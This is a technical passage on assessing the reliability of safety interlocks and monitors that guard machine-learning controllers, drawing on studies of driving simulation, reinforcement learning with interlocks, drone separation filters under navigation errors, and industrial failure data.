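An assessor who has studied an interlock's design usually has some confidence in it before testing starts. Bayesian inference can combine that confidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over the possible values of the pfd. In a 2020 paper on road testing, Zhao and colleagues warn that people often choose this distribution for mathematical convenience. When testing produces few or no failures, the unjustified details of that choice can largely determine the result.

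Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The method then searches all the distributions that fit this belief for the one that gives the least support to the claim. For a claim that the failure probability is at most p, where p is larger than ε, the worst case puts probability θ on ε and the rest just above p, where testing has the most trouble ruling it out. After n tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

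θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the furnace owner's assessor starts out 90% confident that the trip's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, about 830 failure-free tests are enough for 95% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, instead of 3,000. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, it takes about 5,700. No amount of testing can support a claim below 10⁻⁴, because the starting belief provides no basis for one.

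Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. They compare their results with a RAND Corporation study, which used the classical calculation to find that a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver, at about one death per 92 million miles. In their analysis, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

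The saving comes entirely from the 90% figure, so that figure needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple safety subsystems without machine learning could provide this support, since engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The assessment of the whole car then starts from the argument that the interlock is fault-free. They also note that a constant failure rate is only a first approximation, because further training changes which failures the safety subsystem has to handle.

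After a larger update, the amount of driving a new version needs depends on how certain the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one, which has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is completely certain, the new version needs no driving. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the car meets the engineering goal.

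These figures apply to the whole car. An assessor can't simply reuse the 99% for the interlock's pfd, which rose when controller 2 replaced controller 1 even though accidents fell.

Conservative inference can require a great deal of testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that it takes 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that the fatality rate is 20% below that of human drivers, compared with about 5 billion by the classical method. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that under some starting beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

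Salako and Muhammad show how that can happen when a monitor can fail either by missing a hazard or by intervening unnecessarily. Suppose the assessor believes that even a good monitor makes some errors, but can't rule out that those errors are all unnecessary interventions. On the most sceptical reading, one missed hazard then proves that this monitor isn't a good one. If the records show only that the monitor failed, and not how, the assessor could wrongly conclude that a modest run of successes had restored the claim. Engineers should therefore record missed hazards and unnecessary interventions separately.

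### Estimating spurious trips from ordinary running

Engineers can measure false trips much faster than failures on demand, because an interlock can trip falsely at any time during ordinary running. No one has to create a demand. The standard ISO 21448 for road vehicles has a stopping rule that suits this purpose, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives as

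exposure without an event = −ln(α) / rate,

where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is no better than the stated rate. The standard uses the rule for hazardous behaviour on the road, but the mathematics is the same for false trips. With α at 5%, showing that a furnace trips falsely less than once in ten years takes 30 furnace-years without a false trip. If one occurs sooner, the test has failed.

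Suppose a company runs 100 identical furnaces for a year with no false trips and no failures on demand. It can be 95% confident that the false trip rate is below 0.03 per furnace per year. If each furnace averages 0.5 demands a year, there have been only about 50 demands, so the company can be 95% confident only that the pfd is below about 0.06.

When false trips are common, engineers can estimate their rate directly. If an emergency braking system brakes unnecessarily about once every 10,000 kilometres, a million kilometres of driving gives around 100 false trips, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% if they are independent. One badly fitted sensor can cause dozens of false trips in a week, so engineers should count such a cluster as one incident when they calculate the uncertainty.

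They also have to check that each trip really was false. A separate temperature record may be enough to check this for a furnace, but a vehicle requires the same reconstruction as before. Counting every unexplained trip as false would overstate the false-trip rate and might lead the owner to raise a limit that was working properly.

The false trip rate also depends on the controller. If a retrained controller runs the furnace 20 degrees hotter to save time, it leaves less room for sensor error, and a sensor that reads slightly high will trip the furnace more often. The company should therefore restart the count after each retraining, but with 100 furnaces it can collect another 30 furnace-years in less than four months.

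## Experiments that retrain the controller and keep the interlock fixed

The earlier example of three driving controllers used invented figures to illustrate coverage. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured such figures in a driving simulator for *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained one controller, saved it at five stages of training, and tested how well the same emergency braking monitor guarded each version. They had found no earlier study of this question.

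### Five controllers and one braking monitor

The CARLA simulator models a city with traffic and pedestrians. The controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. It learned by trial and error guided by a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). The monitor had no learned parts. It compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and braked if the car was running out of room to stop. The controller didn't use the lidar, so a single faulty sensor could not give both bad data.

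Terrosi and colleagues created 2,400 scenarios by combining 150 routes with four traffic levels and four random seeds. Each route had a different starting point and passed through 15 other places. The default traffic level was 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

To compare driving with and without the monitor, the researchers recorded each unguarded drive until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed the same actions with the monitor running. If they had driven each route again with the monitor on, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. In the replay, the monitor could raise an alarm at any time but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that this braking prevented.

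| Controller | Default traffic: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Doubled vehicles: crashes per km alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
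| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In default traffic, training cut the controller's own crash rate by 69%, from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre. Coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the guarded car's crash rate fell by less, ending 45% lower than with controller 1.

With twice as many vehicles, controller 5 crashed 26% less often than controller 2 without the interlock, but 18% more often with it. The guarded car also did worse with controller 5 at the other three traffic levels, by 4% to 14%.

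With twice as many vehicles, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per kilometre for controller 2 and failed to prevent 0.17. For controller 5, the figures were 0.31 and 0.20. Training had reduced only the crashes that the monitor was already preventing. An engineer who counted only successful interventions would have seen them fall by 41% and could easily have concluded that the system had become safer.

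In the same data, the product formula underestimates the crash rate when an engineer reuses an old coverage figure. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the guarded car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with controller 5. Multiplying controller 5's unguarded crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor missed with controller 2 gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The false alarm rate also varied between controllers, but it didn't follow their crash rates. In default traffic, the monitor raised an alarm on 0.5% of safe time steps with controller 1, 0.8% with controller 4 and 0.6% with controller 5. With twice as many vehicles, the rate rose from 0.4% with controller 1 to 0.8% with controller 5. The simulator ran at ten steps a second, so 0.8% averages one step with a false alarm every 12 or 13 seconds, although one long alarm can fill several steps. These rates are probably too high,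 because Terrosi and colleagues counted every alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, including any that correctly warned of the coming hazard.

### How much the simulation proves

Terrosi and colleagues give no error bars, but the design allows a rough estimate. Each drive ended at its first crash, so no controller could have more than 600 crashes at one traffic level. With doubled vehicles, at most about 150 of controller 2's crashes and 240 of controller 5's got past the monitor. These counts give the ratio of the two crash rates a standard error of at least 10%, so chance could plausibly explain the 18% increase. The agreement across traffic levels makes chance less likely, but all four levels used the same routes, so they aren't independent. The evidence for falling coverage is much stronger, because the drop of 19 percentage points is several times the standard error, which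 is around three points if most drives ended in a crash.

The controllers also came from a single training run. Another run with a different random seed might have produced a fifth controller whose mistakes the monitor caught more often. The published results are consistent with training having removed the easy hazards first, but they don't sort the crashes by kind, so they don't show which hazards were hard.

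Terrosi and colleagues stress that the car was immature. Even with the monitor, controller 5 crashed about once every eight kilometres in default traffic. The high crash rate gave them plenty of crashes to count, but they don't offer the numbers as a guide to any real vehicle. They also treated all crashes alike, from touching a fence at 10 kilometres per hour to hitting pedestrians at 50.

Their monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, because it never braked during the safe part of a drive. On a real road, braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues point out that training can therefore make the guarded car less safe in a second way. A better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that prompt the monitor to brake at a dangerous moment.

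They conclude that a safety argument can't assume these reversals are rare or impossible, though they don't claim the reversals are common. In practice, they say, engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much more work than assessing each separately.

No one appears to have published a replication. Terrosi and colleagues proposed one with more mature controllers and repeated training, to learn how often coverage falls and by how much. The measured evidence for a reversal still comes from one controller in one simulator, but the mathematical argument that a reversal is possible doesn't depend on the experiment.

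### Scoring the benefit and the cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* offers a common way to report results like these. Besides the safety gain and residual hazard described earlier, it defines availability cost, the useful work the machine loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unguarded network.

If every crash counts equally and a perfect controller never crashes, the driving results with doubled vehicles translate as follows:

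| | Controller 2 | Controller 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of the controller alone, crashes per km | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Safety gain, crashes prevented per km | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Residual hazard, crashes remaining per km | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Safety gain can fall because the controller makes fewer mistakes and leaves the monitor less to prevent, so a fall isn't necessarily a bad sign. Passengers are exposed to the residual hazard, so that is the figure to compare between versions. The scores depend on the network being guarded, so an engineer has to measure them again after retraining.

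The driving experiment can't show how much false alarms reduce availability, because they never slowed the car. Experiments that train the controller with the interlock switched on do allow a comparison of the work done with and without it.

### Training with the interlock switched on

Developers have good reason to leave the interlock on during training, because reinforcement learning explores by trying actions, and on a real machine some of those actions would break something. But when the interlock replaces an action, it complicates what the controller learns from that action.

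*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, the interlock counts as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm receives the action that the controller proposed and the outcome. If the controller proposes full throttle but the interlock brakes and the journey goes well, the algorithm credits the good outcome to full throttle. In the second, the interlock counts as part of the controller, and the algorithm trains a combined controller that takes only safe actions.

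In the first arrangement, the controller may come to depend on its interlock. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* by training 880 controllers. Run-time assurance is their term for an interlock that checks and changes a controller's actions. They used three simulated tasks, two learning algorithms, four kinds of interlock and several ways of connecting the interlock to the training, and trained ten controllers with different random seeds for each combination. They then tested each controller 100 times with the interlock on and 100 times with it off.

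In the most informative task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The interlock enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The table gives results for the two-dimensional version, with a Simplex interlock that simulates its backup manoeuvre to determine whether to take over. The learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which is widely used. The table reports interventions and violations as the average number of time steps per attempt, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps.

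| Training method | Interventions, interlock on | Violations, interlock off | Docked, interlock on | Docked, interlock off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock, no penalty | 191 | 144 | 73% | 27% |
| No interlock, penalty for violations | 0.6 | 1.0 | 91% | 93% |
| Interlock on, no penalty | 137 | 148 | 92% | 34% |
| Interlock on, penalty for interventions | 108 | 148 | 73% | 46% |

The controllers in the third row perform very well with the interlock on. With it off, they exceed a safety limit on 84% of time steps and dock about a third of the time instead of nine times in ten. This makes them especially risky in a machine whose interlock can fail unnoticed.

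Hamilton and colleagues found that controllers sometimes learn to depend on the interlock, and that this varied with the random seed and the task. When they trained controllers to balance a pendulum, most methods produced controllers that needed almost no interventions and did equally well without the interlock. In the three-dimensional docking task, controllers trained with the same kind of interlock and the same penalty needed about one intervention per 1,000 attempts, and docked 92% of the time without the interlock.

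The word "dependence" may also overstate the interlock's effect. Controllers trained with neither an interlock nor a penalty broke the limits just as often, on 144 steps per attempt. In this case, controllers trained with the interlock on had mostly failed to learn to stay within the limits, rather than picking up bad habits from it. The reward penalised both groups for arriving too fast to dock, but not for breaking the speed limit on the way.

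The two penalties in the table also differed greatly in size. Each time step above the speed limit carried a penalty of at least 0.1 points and each intervention a penalty of 0.001, while docking earned 1 point. The total penalty for the 108 interventions in the last row was therefore about the same as the penalty for a single speeding step in training without the interlock. A heavier intervention penalty might have removed the dependence. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of its size to future work.

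Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the interlock's corrected action as though the controller had chosen it, hoping the controller would learn from the correction. In the same docking task, controllers trained this way docked on 2% of attempts with the interlock on and never with it off. The researchers suggest that the constant corrections near the limits kept the controllers from exploring other options.

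They recommend training without the interlock and penalising violations when violations during training do no harm, as in a simulator. If training must be safe, they recommend leaving the interlock on and penalising its interventions. They found that a Simplex interlock with a predefined safe region produced the most reliable controllers, probably because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the controller explore more. They report less dependence with their second learning algorithm, but its controllers rarely docked, so that comparison is weak evidence.

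### Interventions and demands

A controller that relies on its interlock places many more demands on it. The interlock acted on 0.6 steps per attempt for the penalised controllers trained without it, but on 137 for the unpenalised ones trained with it. The number of separate demands probably rose less than this more than 200-fold increase, because the interlock acts on many consecutive steps during one long approach at excessive speed. But an interlock that acts on 28% of steps is no longer a low-demand device, so engineers should judge it by its dangerous failures per hour.

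But an interlock can also intervene when there is no demand. When Hamilton and colleagues guarded penalised controllers with a filter instead of a switch, the filter changed 135 actions per attempt, although without it the same controllers broke a limit on only 1.2 steps. Most of the corrections were therefore spurious trips in the sense used here, but they were small and did little harm. Measured by docking, availability fell by about one percentage point, from 69% of attempts without the filter to 68% with it.

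In the three-dimensional task, another filter changed every action. Without it, penalised controllers docked in 80% of attempts and broke a limit on only 1.3 steps per attempt. With it, they docked in only 3% of attempts, so an operator would soon switch such an interlock off.

Hamilton and colleagues report interventions with the interlock on and violations with it off, but not the violations that the interlock failed to stop, so their results don't show its coverage. Terrosi and colleagues had asked whether using the monitor's alarms in training would reduce coverage further, which is still unanswered.

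### How interventions change during training

In several experiments, interventions became rarer as training went on. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained a controller for a pendulum, then let it continue learning with a backup controller in place. During the last 1,000 runs of retraining, the backup took over only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a similar change for a simulated drifting car. Early in training, the filter altered the planned path heavily, and the car still strayed far enough to end the episode. Later, the controller planned smoother paths that needed fewer corrections.

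Part of this improvement would happen anyway. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), controllers that trained without a filter also broke the safety limits less often as they learned, while those behind a valid filter stayed safe throughout. The paper also proves that training behind a filter doesn't lower the controller's eventual performance if the filter permits enough actions, which removes a common objection to leaving such an interlock on.

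How developers train the controller affects how often the filter overrides it in service. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists two kinds of penalty for corrections, one fixed and one proportional to the size of the correction, and notes that some developers phase the filter out during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead uses the same filter in training and in service, so that the controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports that performance fell and safety slipped slightly when the controller was no longer trained through its filter. The paper suggests that the controller may have proposed more unsafe actions, which made it harder to train the filter, itself a learned component. When a finished filter was frozen and a new controller was trained through it, the pair did about as well as the original.

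The interlock's interventions don't always become rare. The controller in *Learning When to Act* (2026) normally chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers fixed the waiting time in the pendulum task, the interlock took over on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved much like a conventional controller. An interlock that intervenes this often is controlling the machine most of the time, so its failure rate is close to that of the whole machine.

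In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) define the intervention rate as the share of time steps on which the controller proposes an action that the interlock does not allow. People may be tempted to use this rate as a measure of safety because it is easy to log. The researchers trained controllers to steer a simple simulated vehicle around ten obstacles, then changed the vehicle. A lighter vehicle or a stronger accelerator led to more interventions, but the controllers reached their goals about as often as before or more often.

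A rising intervention rate doesn't show that the machine is doing worse, and the driving simulation shows that interventions can fall while accidents rise. To tell whether the controller has become safer or the interlock is missing more dangerous events, engineers need a record of those events that doesn't come from the interlock. Terrosi and colleagues had one because they first drove every route without the monitor. A team with a real vehicle can't let it crash to get that record, so it would have to rely on simulation or separate sensors.

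In their experiment, Stolz and colleagues also tested an interlock that stayed fixed while the machine changed. The interlock keeps the distance to each obstacle greater than the braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its braking force. With the original values of m = 1 and F = 2, a vehicle moving at speed 1 needs a distance of 0.25 to stop. If the braking force drops to 0.5, it needs a distance of 1, but an interlock with the old value still lets it get as close as 0.25 at that speed. They saw collisions, mainly with weak brakes and heavy vehicles. The collisions disappeared when they gave the interlock the new values, without retraining the controller.

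## Experiments in which controller and interlock rely on the same faulty measurements

The interlock in Stolz and colleagues' experiment failed because it used an outdated braking force, even though its measurements of distance and speed were correct. An interlock with a perfect model can also fail if its measurements are wrong. A mathematical proof of safety doesn't prevent this, because the proof applies to the state that the interlock calculates from its sensors. If the controller uses the same sensors, one bad reading can cause the controller to propose a dangerous action and the interlock to accept it.

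Better software can't fully make up for faulty measurements. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a landing aircraft hitting a ground vehicle. The monitor has only the vehicles' perceived positions, so even the "ideal monitor" that the paper uses as its standard can misjudge the risk.

### A barrier filter, step by step

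Many filters with a guarantee use a barrier function, h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter refuses any action that would bring h towards zero too quickly. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a filter of this kind that should keep small delivery drones at least 100 metres apart. When one drone follows another along a straight line, with a gap of r metres and a closing speed of c metres per second, their function becomes

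h = r² − 100² − αrc.

The constant α sets how much weight the filter gives to closing speed. In the example below it is 5 seconds.

Every second, the filter calculates the current h and predicts h one second ahead for each of the drone's three possible actions: slowing down by 2.57 metres per second, holding its speed, or speeding up by the same amount. It allows an action if the predicted h is at least 80% of the current h. The drone then takes the allowed action closest to the one its controller proposed. If the filter allows none, the drone takes the action with the highest predicted h. As long as the predictions are right and at least one action is allowed, h can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

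Suppose a drone is 200 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second. Then h is 40,000 − 10,000 − 10,000, or 20,000, and an action must leave it at 16,000 or more. If satellite navigation places each drone 40 metres too far from the other, the reported gap is 280 metres. The filter then calculates h as 54,400, and an action must leave the calculated value at 43,520 or more.

| Action | Predicted h with the true gap (at least 16,000 needed) | Predicted h with the reported gap (at least 43,520 needed) |
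|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 13,350, refused | 44,710, allowed |
| Hold speed | 16,600, allowed | 49,400, allowed |
| Slow down | 19,930, allowed | 54,170, allowed |

The filter stops the drone from speeding up when the positions are correct but allows it when they are faulty. The faulty positions also make the controller more likely to propose speeding up, because it receives the same incorrect gap of 280 metres.

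A safety margin solves this problem only if it is at least as large as the total error, which here is 80 metres. If the filter subtracts 60 metres from every reported gap, it works with 220 metres and again prevents the drone from speeding up. But as the drones converge, the filter can let the reported gap shrink almost to 160 metres, which it treats as 100. The true gap is then only about 80 metres.

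Zongo and Wei mention earlier filters by Dean and colleagues that build such a margin into the constraint and guarantee safety when perception errors are bounded. Engineers still need to know the bound, both for this guarantee and for the ceiling that Wan and colleagues proved for any action generator.

### Drones with degraded satellite navigation

Zongo and Wei simulated about 65 drones at a time on crossing and merging delivery routes. Each drone followed a fixed route and avoided the others only by changing speed. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning with accurate positions, and it caused only 0.02 near mid-air collisions per run when positions were accurate.

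They then degraded the positions and speeds. If s is the true state and ξ a false one, the drones received

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ,

where R sets the severity, from 0 for perfect navigation up to 1. The false state could differ from the true one by up to 60 metres along each map axis and 2 metres per second in speed. Zongo and Wei always chose the false state that best hid the danger, so the drones appeared farther apart and slower to converge than they were. Real navigation errors would often be less harmful. An error that shifted both drones by the same amount, for instance, wouldn't change the gap between them.

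The controller and the safety filters received the same degraded signal. Both filters that Zongo and Wei compared first assumed a maximum severity of degradation, R_max, and calculated the most dangerous true state that could have produced the signal. At an R_max of 0.7, the calculated state placed two drones up to 84 metres closer together than the signal did.

The action filter then applied the barrier test to this worst-case state and overrode the controller if necessary. The observation filter gave the controller the worst-case state in place of the reported one and never overrode the action it chose.

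The action filter barely changed the near-collision rate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant at any R_max the researchers tested. At an R_max of up to 0.7, the filter overrode a fairly small share of the controller's decisions. At an R_max of 1, it overrode nearly all of them when navigation was good, but the drones were no safer. At least one action almost always passed the barrier test, so a lack of safe options doesn't explain the result.

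The observation filter did much better. The table gives near-collisions per run over 100 runs at each level, with R_max at 0.7. The second column shows the largest error in the gap between two drones along one map axis, calculated from the 60-metre limit for each drone.

| Severity R | Largest error in gap | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 30 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
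| 0.35 | 42 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 60 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 90 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 120 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the levels tested, the rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres.

These results fit the simple example. The filter did worse at the highest severity, where the error of up to 120 metres exceeded its 84-metre margin. When Zongo and Wei set R_max to 0.1, which reduced the margin to 12 metres, near-collisions stayed close to the unfiltered rate at every severity from 0.25 upwards.

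A rate of 0.01 is one event in 100 runs, so the true rate could be several times higher, but the difference between 31 events and one is far too large to be due to chance. The increase from two events to eight with perfect navigation is less certain, although the researchers also saw an increase with perfect navigation when they set R_max to 1.

Zongo and Wei think the action filter failed because it looks only one second ahead, whereas the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Overriding one step can spoil the rest of the manoeuvre. Their other tests partly support this. Giving more weight to closing speed made the action filter intervene in encounters that the controller would have handled on its own, and the drones did worse with α at 20 seconds than with no filter. But they didn't test a filter that looks further ahead, so they haven't isolated the cause. They also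 note that the filter had only three actions to choose from, and that filters trained together with their controllers have done well elsewhere.

The observation filter can't replace an interlock because it works only if the controller responds correctly to the corrected positions. If the controller ignores nearby drones, making a drone appear closer won't change its response. The 90% reduction therefore applies only to this controller, and engineers would have to measure it again after retraining. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that only the action filter offers a guarantee independent of the controller, which a certification authority may require. They also assumed that the drones' headings were correct, and a heading error could make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

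### A monitor as a sensor with error rates

Engineers can choose a margin if they know how large the errors can get, but often they know only how frequently the monitor is wrong. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a paper on radio networks, describes a model by Sylvester Kaczmarek for this case. Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors and uses its measured miss rate, its false-alarm rate and the distribution of its delays to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure over a limited period. Al-Eryani considers this the strongest existing form of the safety guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

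A simplified sum, which is not Kaczmarek's own formula, shows how such measurements can give a bound. Suppose the controller makes d dangerous errors an hour, the monitor misses a fraction m of them, and it responds too late to a fraction l of those it detects. If a timely response always prevents harm, then over T hours

P(accident) ≤ dT × [m + (1 − m)l].

Suppose there are two dangerous errors an hour, and the interlock misses 0.1% of them and responds late to 0.05% of the rest. The bound for ten hours is then 20 × 0.0015, or 0.03. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per 100,000 checks would also cause about 3.6 unnecessary stops in the same ten hours.

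This calculation can fail when the controller and monitor share measurements. Suppose one in 20 of the controller's dangerous errors comes from a bad reading that also makes the monitor miss the error. The miss rate is then at least 5%, and the bound rises to about 1, which gives no assurance. Testers who injected faults only into the controller would still measure a miss rate of 0.1%, because the monitor would receive correct readings.

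Even a properly measured miss rate is uncertain, because it is estimated from a limited number of failures. To allow for this, the bound by Sinha and colleagues adds 1/(n + 1) to the target miss rate, where n is the number of recorded failures, in addition to the earlier term for changed conditions. With a 1% target and 99 recorded failures, the limit is 2% before allowing for any change in conditions.

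*Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties over Stochastic Detectors* can estimate a monitor's error rates before the monitor is built. It calculates them from the error rates of the individual detectors that the monitor will combine, and includes a step to infer which detectors are independent. In a test on an autonomous underwater vehicle, the method produced accurate estimates from detector records alone. The independence step matters because murky water can make two detectors fail at once.

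Delays need the same care, because a supervisor that is usually fast can still respond too late in its slowest cases. In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek put a fixed supervisor around a learned controller for a lunar rover. The controller ran on a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, and the supervisor ran on a microcontroller. The supervisor's response time had a median of 0.35 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 0.48, well within the control cycle of 2 milliseconds. At 500 cycles a second, however, about five responses each second take longer than 0.48 milliseconds, and a bound on the delay needs to account for how much longer.

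An interlock's longest delay can far exceed its average. The Simplex design in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* took 0.0281 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, nearly 150 times as long. The worst case is still less than a tenth of the design's 50-millisecond control period, but the discrepancy needs further investigation, according to the paper. If the interlock shares a processor with the controller, engineers should measure the delay with the controller running at full load, because times measured on an idle processor may be too short.

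One rule in Kaczmarek's supervisor requires a predicted time to collision of more than two seconds. Kaczmarek tested each rule on more than 10,000 synthetic states. Such tests give the rule its inputs directly, so they can find mistakes in the logic but not in the measurement of distance.

All these calculations assume that errors occur at a stable rate. Al-Eryani's main point is that deliberate corruption of the measurements has no such rate, so a bound based on measured rates no longer holds.

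### Separate sensors

The most direct remedy is to give the interlock its own sensor of a different physical kind. A radar on each drone, for example, would not depend on satellite signals, so reflections from buildings could no longer cause the same error in both the controller and the interlock. In the earlier furnace calculation, a separate temperature sensor removed about three-quarters of the accidents that the shared one had added.

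Measurements from a more trustworthy source can have a similar effect. Al-Eryani modelled a radio network with six cells, in which the monitor used some measurements reported by phones and others calculated inside the base station. Three trusted counters inside the base station raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. Al-Eryani cautions that the exact numbers apply only to this small network. Unexpectedly, two trusted counters in adjacent cells worked better than two placed farther apart.

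Giving the interlock its own sensor removes only one shared cause of failure. The emergency braking monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulation had its own lidar and still failed to prevent many of the crashes. A second sensor also helps little if both sets of readings pass through the same learned model before they reach the interlock. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey learned models that predict the consequences of actions in *Towards Safe World Models*. They warn that shared representations and shared training data create common-mode failures when one model helps both to propose actions and to evaluate them. This is a general warning rather than an experimental result, but the same reasoning applies to a shared sensor.

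Letting either sensor trip the interlock causes more spurious trips, as with the furnace's second channel. Requiring both to agree would bring back the original problem, since the bad satellite reading could then prevent a trip even when the radar's warning is correct. An alarm that sounds when the sensors disagree avoids this problem, but designers still have to decide what the machine should do then.

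### Wider margins

A wider margin needs no new equipment, but it has drawbacks, which the drone study measures most clearly. At an R_max of 1, the action filter allowed for an error of up to 120 metres in the gap. It then overrode the controller on nearly every decision even when navigation was good, so most of its interventions were probably spurious. The observation filter's wide margin may even have caused near-collisions when navigation was working properly. Zongo and Wei also expect this margin to make the drones slow down earlier and more often, which would lengthen flights, but they leave measuring that effect to future work.

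They suggest an R_max of 0.7 to 1 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs. These are starting points, because the right value depends on the size of the errors where the drones fly.

Simulations may not show how much safety margin a physical machine needs. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, the design kept a simulated vehicle safe, but the physical vehicle behaved in ways the model had left out. The researchers had to add safety margins by adjusting how far ahead the monitor predicted.

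Al-Eryani compares two monitors that handle uncertain measurements differently. The cautious monitor intervenes if any state consistent with the readings is dangerous, while the averaging monitor intervenes only if the average of those states is dangerous. In 4,000 simulated cases, the cautious monitor always intervened when the true state was past its limit, but the averaging monitor sometimes failed to. The cautious monitor's approach also causes unnecessary interventions, especially when the readings leave a wide range of possible states.

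Designers could reduce those interventions by waiting until a reading is further past the limit, but Al-Eryani points out that this uses up the margin the backup controller needs to recover. If a drone needs a margin of 84 metres to allow for navigation errors and its designers give up 20 metres to reduce false alarms, a 70-metre error can defeat the filter again.

### Checks for missing data

A freshness check trips the interlock when new readings stop arriving. Without one, an interlock might keep using the last position it received and calculate that a drone is at a safe distance when it has since moved much closer. The check is simple to build, but choosing its settings involves a similar trade-off between delay and false trips.

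Suppose a drone receives ten position messages a second and loses 1% of them at random. An interlock that trips on every missing message would trip about 360 times an hour. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, it trips about once in 28 hours, because three independent losses have a probability of one in a million. Waiting delays the trip by about 0.3 seconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time, so the designers have to add that distance to the margin.

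The once-in-28-hours figure is probably much too optimistic in a city. A building that blocks one message will usually block the next few, so three losses in a row are far more common than calculated. Engineers need to measure how long the gaps last, not just what share of messages the drone loses.

A freshness check also can't detect readings that arrive on time but are wrong. It would not have helped in Zongo and Wei's experiment, where the degradation changed the positions and speeds but not when they arrived. If interference cuts off satellite navigation across a whole district, the check may trip on every drone there at the same moment. The drones in that study can't fly slower than 7.5 metres per second, so they can't stop, and designers need a response that stays safe when all the drones make it at once without knowing exactly where the others are.

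## Service records of interlocks and of learned controllers behind them

A real interlock may go years without a demand, whereas a simulator can produce hundreds in an afternoon. But industry has run so many interlocks for so long that it has a substantial record of how their parts fail. Much of the public data comes from Norwegian oil and gas facilities, whose operators share maintenance records with SINTEF. Much less service data exists for learned controllers.

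### Failure rates of sensors, logic units and valves

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) is based on data from 54 facilities and seven operators. The devices, excluding subsea and well equipment, had run for more than three billion hours in total. Equipment experts and plant staff read about 30,000 maintenance notices and work orders and classified the failures by hand. Besides dangerous failures, they counted safe failures, which make a device act needlessly or leave it in a safe state. The safe failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false trips caused by the device's own failures.

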